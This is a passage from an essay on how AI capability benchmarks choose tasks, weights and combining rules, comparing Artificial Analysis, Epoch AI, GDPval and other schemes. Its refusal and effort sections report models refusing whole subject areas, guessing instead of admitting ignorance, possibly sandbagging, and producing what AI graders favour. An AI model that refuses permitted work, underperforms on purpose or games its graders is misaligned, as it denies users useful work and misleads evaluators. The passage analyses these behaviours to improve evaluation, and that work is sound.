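Correlations compare models with one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that all models share. Finding one requires an outside standard, such as human performance.

Hou and colleagues found that the models had an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses. When asked to repeat nine digits in order, the models were right about 75% of the time and people about 33%. When asked to repeat three digits backward, the models were right 61% of the time and people 96%. When asked to name a color while ignoring a word for a different color, the models were right 56% of the time and people 93%. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the nine-digit task didn't test their memory as it tests a person's. The study left out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and the largest models it included did much better on the color task.

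Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten leading models from 2025, including closed ones, and found similarly uneven performance between text and images. In one task, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses points for reopening boxes that can't contain one. The models could always see a record of their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when the task used only images, but 0.99 when text described the same situation. The 11 people who took the test did about equally well with text and images, and averaged 0.98 when they had a record of their moves. On pattern puzzles, text was harder than images for people but easier for the models.

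Newer models are much stronger, but their abilities are still uneven. Three leading models tie on ARC-AGI-1 but score far apart on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, where Gemini 4 Argon comes last of the three. Gemini's rank in an average of these and other tests therefore depends heavily on the weight given to ARC-AGI-3.

Improving one ability can also weaken another. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did better on a test of following instructions, but worse on a test of reasoning about stories than their general ability would predict. The data are observational, so the tuning may not have caused the difference.

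Krakauer looks for similar trade-offs by removing the general factor and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten correlations between pairs of tests become negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of specialized abilities that the general factor had hidden. However, the method would produce about the same average even if only noise were left. The general factor is nearly an equally weighted average of the five tests, so subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to almost zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others, which makes the correlations average about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond the general factor, though the sample is only 19 models.

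### Chosen tasks and all possible tasks

The same arithmetic explains how a strong general factor can coexist with the no-free-lunch theorem. There are 128 deterministic rules for predicting the eight three-bit strings, and each rule's scores on the eight strings add up to 12. A rule that gains points on some strings must therefore lose them on others. Across all 128 rules, the correlation between scores on two different strings is −1/7 when averaged over all pairs of strings.

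If all agents tie overall on a complete set of tasks but their scores differ on individual tasks, some tasks must be negatively correlated, so the guarantee about weights can't apply. For every exam that rewards right answers, a complete set also includes one that rewards wrong answers. A knowledgeable student who isn't told which exam he is taking will lose on the second whatever he gains on the first.

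People choose test tasks from a world with regularities, and usually tasks that at least some person or machine can do. They don't write exams of the second type, or ask a model to predict strings with no pattern. Knowing how to read, count or plan helps with many of the chosen tasks, so scores on them can rise together even though no such pattern exists across all possible tasks. The general factor depends on which tasks are chosen and which systems are tested. If we added Deep Blue and a thousand other specialized programs to a sample of language models, the correlations between scores would fall, even if the tasks stayed the same.

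Giving a mathematics test 20% of the weight instead of 10% is a fairly minor decision if mathematics scores correlate strongly with the rest. Leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero, and correlations among the remaining tasks can't show how systems would have ranked on it.

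## Choosing tasks and weights for capability benchmarks

Anyone who designs a capability benchmark has to choose tasks, scales, weights and a rule for combining scores, the same choices that decided whether agent A or agent B was more intelligent.

Tasks and weights differ across four prominent benchmark designs. Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index infers them from test results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives equal weight to ten human abilities. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests work from occupations that contribute a lot to the US economy.

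| | Tasks | Scale | Weights | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge | Mostly the share of tasks passed | 5% to 15% per test | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Epoch AI | 41 existing benchmarks | A score from 0 to 1 on each | Inferred from the results | Fitted curves |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities | Proficiency compared with a well-educated adult | 10% each | Arithmetic mean |
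| GDPval | Work products from 44 occupations | Preference over a professional's work | Equal for each occupation | Share of comparisons won or tied |

### Weights set by hand

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current Index has four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) worth 25% each. The tests within them have unequal weights. In science, for example, a test of research workflows counts for 15% and a set of hard physics problems for 10%.

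The Index's category names only roughly describe what earns points. Coding officially counts for 25% of the score, but in four tests that make up 55% of it, the model works by running commands or code on a computer. One of them, AA-Briefcase, simulates office projects that last several weeks. A model that uses a command line poorly will therefore lose points in three of the four categories.

A test's influence also depends on how its scores are scaled. AA-Briefcase produces an *Elo rating*, a number calculated from comparisons between pairs of competitors, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the Index. If it divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5 points, although the weight would still be 15%.

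GDP.pdf tests models on questions about long professional documents. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 criteria per task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 25% of the tasks. At 95% it would pass 51%, so a modest improvement in the answers can double the score. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, which would rise only from 90% to 95%, but that figure doesn't count toward the Index.

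A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score close to 100%, so Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its Index. On September 4, 2026, it dropped a set of graduate-level science questions for this reason. Under the revised Index, Claude Fable 5.1 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, four points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September 9, the firm had replaced two more tests, worth 15% of the total. GPT-6 Astra then led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

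Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for the second change. Both new tests cover harder or broader work, and one has secret questions that developers can't train on. But no selection of tests is neutral between two models that are good at different things. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on the new terminal test and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, and that difference alone is worth 0.7 points on the Index to Astra.

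Scores from different versions of the Index aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 50 in September, after the Index had become harder. In the November version, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59) (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

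### Weights inferred from results

Epoch AI wanted a scale that would outlast individual benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how steep the curve is. Epoch AI estimates these values together from every result it has, so nobody has to decide by hand how difficult a benchmark is.

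Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. On a second benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 170, the model at 160 should score 27%. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is. Evaluators can then compare an old model tested only on the first with a new one tested only on the second. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks this way.

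The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 150. When the index was launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can typically complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, just above GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 159.0 to 164.9, so the difference is too small to show which model is more capable.

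A benchmark most affects the capability estimates for models near its difficulty. It barely affects the estimates for models that score close to 0% or 100%, because a wide range of capabilities would produce the same score. This handles outgrown tests better than a fixed weight, which keeps counting a test that no longer separates the leading models until someone removes it.

But Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks, looking for ones that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If half of them tested mathematics, the capability that best fitted the data would be largely mathematical. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

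### Equal weights on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from decades of human test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage.

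With equal weights, the score depends on how the list divides up the mind. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory counts for 30% and mathematics for 10%. If we merged the three into one and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5's score would rise to about 65%. Psychologists have evidence that these kinds of memory are distinct in people, but that isn't evidence that memory matters three times as much as mathematics.

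Scoring against human performance also caps the score for each ability. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so GPT-5.6 could score no higher, even though it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The cap is reasonable for deciding whether a system has reached the human level, but it makes the measure a poor way to rank systems that have passed that level in some abilities.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

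Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. Perfect mathematics doesn't help a system remember what somebody told it yesterday. Fourati uses a family of averages called power means:

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The power mean of n scores with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count.

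We can see the difference with the Intelligence Index's category scores for Mistral Large 4, which Raschka lists.

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 40.6 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
| Imaginary even model | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The arithmetic mean puts Mistral Large 4 first, and the geometric mean puts the even model first.

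A geometric mean can be too severe. GPT-5's single zero makes its geometric mean zero, the same score as a system that can do nothing. Fourati therefore averages over a range of values of p, from severe to lenient, which gives GPT-5 about 24%. That is more sensible than zero, but it also requires choosing the range of p.

Which mean is better depends on how people will use the system. If a job has several stages and one failure ruins it, a low score should drag down the total. If users can send each task to whichever model does it best, a model's weak areas hardly matter.

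The arithmetic and geometric means also respond differently to the scales of the tests. Doubling everyone's scores on one test can change a ranking by arithmetic mean but not one by geometric mean. Adding ten points to everyone's scores on that test can change only the ranking by geometric mean. A geometric mean therefore needs each test to have a meaningful zero, and setting zero at an Elo rating of 500 would be arbitrary.

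### Tasks chosen by economic value

OpenAI chose the tasks in GDPval for their economic importance rather than the mental abilities they test. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then picked the occupations within them that have the highest total earnings and mostly involve work on a computer. Experienced professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the original 2025 study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied a little under half of the comparisons.

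Legg and Hutter wanted their weights to be independent of any culture. GDPval, by contrast, is deliberately based on American office work, so plumbing and unpaid childcare have no weight. Economic value determines which occupations are included, but not how much each one counts. Each of the 44 occupations has five tasks in the public set, so a small profession has the same weight as a large one.

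Epoch AI expects progress on such benchmarks to track economic usefulness, but considers their tasks too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. In most jobs, people also have to work out what needs doing, ask colleagues for missing information and deal with the consequences of their earlier mistakes. AA-Briefcase comes closer to these conditions because its tasks belong to longer projects, but the model does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its own earlier work.

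### Near-duplicate tasks

Benchmarks accumulate tasks that test much the same thing, which shifts the average as splitting mazes into three tasks did. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at mazes, while agent C scores 0.3 at chess and 0.8 at mazes. With one maze task and equal weights, both average 0.55. Adding two nearly identical maze tasks raises C's average to 0.675 and lowers A's to 0.375.

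Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Nash averaging* in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They treat evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Both can choose at random, with any probabilities. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. Each task's weight is its probability in the equilibrium.

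If chess has a weight of w, A scores 0.2 + 0.7w and C scores 0.8 − 0.5w. The first player can get more than 0.55 by picking A when w is above one half, or C when it is below. The task player therefore gives chess a weight of exactly one half. With three copies of the maze, the task player still gives chess one half and splits the rest among the mazes, so A and C still tie at 0.55 even if no one notices that the mazes are copies.

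One drawback of the method is that adding an agent can change the scores of agents already tested, because the weights depend on which agents are in the comparison. Another is that it favors tasks that the best agents find hard. If we played the game with raw scores and included one task that no agent could do, that task would get all the weight and every agent would tie at zero.

### Letting tasks vote

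*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot et al., 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents, as Alexander did with his infinitely many environments. With a finite list of tasks, majority votes can form a cycle, as they did with X, Y and Z.

Lanctot and colleagues recommend *maximal lotteries*, a method that gives each agent a probability instead of always naming one winner. It sets the probabilities so that an agent drawn from the lottery does at least as well, on average, as any rival in head-to-head votes. In the circle, X, Y and Z each get one third.

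Copies of an agent have to share its probability, so a company can't gain by entering five versions of the same model. But each copy of a task adds a vote, so with three mazes and one game of chess, C beats A by three votes to one. Voting solves the problem of differing score scales but not that of near-duplicate tasks. It can also favor a model that is slightly better at four tasks and very bad at a fifth.

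### Ability profiles

Another approach is to choose weights only once somebody has a particular job in mind. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate test questions on 18 scales. Most of the scales describe what a question demands, such as a kind of knowledge or reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time, and the 18 levels form its profile.

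Suppose a tax question demands level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in calculation. A model with levels 5 and 3 will probably answer it correctly, while one with levels 3 and 5 probably won't, although both average 4. Zhou and colleagues used such levels to predict whether models would succeed on individual questions, including ones from unfamiliar benchmarks. Their predictions were right about 88% of the time for leading models such as GPT-4o. For comparison, if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time.

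Profiles help most when the new task draws on abilities that the scales cover. Each profile has 18 numbers instead of one, so someone who has to choose a single model for a whole company still needs to combine them.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a compromise in which several professions each have their own index, with capabilities weighted by how often they appear in the profession's real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to carrying out multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. An accountant who disagrees with these weights can check them against the work accountants do. Goertzel's measure similarly weighted goals by how likely an agent was to have them.

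### Guessing

An overall score can hide a trait that users care about. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It defines the *hallucination rate* as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

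When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Index in September, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) had found a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because this component had a weight of 5%, the gap of nearly 22 percentage points moved the Index by only 1.1 points, which differences on other tests offset. Someone who relies on a model for drug doses or case law would probably care about that gap more than anything else in the Index.

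The comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 also depends on how accuracy and hallucinations are combined. The newer model answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the older one, but its hallucination rate was nine percentage points higher. AA-Omniscience's own score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which puts both models at about 43. The Intelligence Index instead gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%, so the newer model gains 0.18 points for accuracy but loses 0.45 for hallucinations and comes out slightly worse.

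A low rate isn't enough either, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The lowest rate in early September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Companies' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Neither figure contradicts the 51%, because OpenAI used a different measure. The choice of denominator alone can change the rate greatly. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other two, its error rate is 2% when the denominator is all the questions, but 100% when it is only the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

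The Index doesn't measure some traits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He reports that feedback has been mostly negative, even though the model ranks second, and thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's impression, but it raises a concern about the Index because an AI model does at least some of the grading in tests worth 60% of the total. For 25 of those 60 points, the grader only checks answers against a known solution, which leaves little room for a model to gain points by pleasing it. The risk is greater on AA-Briefcase, where AI judges decide which of two pieces of work has the better analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies there to reduce bias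 toward any one family of models.

### Refusal and effort

A paperclip machine that won't make staples is a thought experiment, but AI models refuse ordinary test questions all the time. Suppose a model is able to do 90 of 100 tasks and declines ten of those. Evaluators could report any of these scores:

- 90%, if they want to know what it can do.
- 80%, if a refusal counts as a failure.
- 89%, if they leave out the refused tasks and count 80 successes in 90 attempts.
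- 87%, if a weaker model takes over the ten refused tasks and completes seven.

This became a practical problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its safeguards can pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its Index, mostly science questions, and included the older model's answers in the score. The score therefore measures a product made of two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another testing company, Vals AI, published one set of results that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. In those subjects, a score that counts refusals as failures measures almost none of the model's knowledge, just as an agent with a fixed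 behavior got the same goal average however skilled it was.

Publishing both scores is better because readers need different ones. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how often it will get a useful answer. A government agency worried about biological weapons wants to know what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards, and a low score caused by refusals would badly mislead it. Evaluators therefore test capability by seeking the model's best performance, using better prompts, more attempts or a version without safeguards. They test tendencies by observing what the model does under ordinary conditions.

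Even the best measurement of capability gives only a lower limit, because a better prompt might have improved the model's performance. The measurement is especially unreliable if the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability.

Low effort is harder to spot than refusal because the model still produces an answer. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval with AI judges. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on it, so on the usual Elo scale the judges would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also took fewer turns per task, 24 compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

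GPT-6 Astra may have stopped while it could still have improved its work, like the models that measured each block only once. But taking few turns can also be a sign of efficiency. On the Index as a whole, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the output. Evaluators could test which explanation is right by telling it to keep checking and improving its work. If its score rose to the level of GPT-5.6 Sol's, that would show it already had the ability.

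GDPval-AA made up 10% of the Index at the time. Artificial Analysis removed it in version 5, so this weakness no longer affects GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task on the Index at its lowest setting and $3.26 at its highest. More effort doesn't always help, and on AA-Omniscience GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at "high" and 43 at the next setting up. A published score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and a customer who pays for less effort may get a noticeably weaker system.

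### Measured generality

Dhar and colleagues think evaluators should ask how well a model performs across many tasks, rather than whether it is intelligent. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests and argue that evaluators need only the first, *generality*, which is the idea that a system should be good at many things. The other two are *stability*, the idea that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and *realism*, the idea that scores reflect a real underlying property called intelligence.

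Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer prepares the robot for all three games. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to give the robot a general "athletic intelligence" and also fails, because no single design can meet the conflicting demands of the three games. The second example is a fair warning about fixed benchmarks, but the third is less persuasive because they stipulate that the demands conflict. In practice, AI systems' scores on many tasks rise together.

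Replacing the word "intelligence" has a clear benefit, because other people can check a claim that a model does well on a stated range of tasks, and that claim doesn't imply anything about understanding or resemblance to a human mind. But Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn at random from a distribution Q, which is still an average across goals. Somebody has to choose Q, which sets how much each task counts. They ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which leaves open what the sample should represent. They also argue mathematically that testing on n tasks tightens the guarantee about future performance by a factor of about √n, but this assumes that future tasks come from the same Q.

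They also supplement the average with a version of Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality. This version is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across levels of difficulty, not across kinds of task. Suppose one system succeeds at everything up to level 5 and nothing beyond it, and another succeeds at half of the tasks at every level up to 10. Both have the same total success, but the formula gives the first a generality of 0.31 and the second 0.15. The first is easier to rely on because we know in advance which tasks it will fail.

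The formula only makes sense for comparing equally capable systems, though. A system that succeeds at everything up to level 1 gets a generality of 3.5, while one that succeeds at everything up to level 10 gets 0.11 because its successes cover a wider range. Evaluators would still have to report capability alongside generality.

### The case for a single number

Without weights, a definition of intelligence based on several factors can't rank every pair of agents. Pfister and Jud consider an agent more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. They don't specify how to weigh these factors, so their definition doesn't determine which of two agents is more intelligent when one is more efficient and the other more versatile. Someone who has to buy one model, or write a law that applies to models above a certain capability,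 needs a way to make such comparisons.

Artificial Analysis is confident that its Index is a more useful overall comparison of language models than any other metric. That is a strong claim from the company that sells the metric, but the Index does have an advantage over informal impressions because the company publishes its weights. People who try several models and form an overall opinion also weight tasks, usually without knowing their weights. Anyone who disagrees with the Index's weights can recalculate the total.

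A single number is also fairly reliable for large differences, because scores on most of these tests are strongly correlated and changing the weights has a limited effect on the ranking. It is much less reliable for a gap of two or three points at the top of a leaderboard, where replacing 15% of the tests moved the second-place system into a tie for first.
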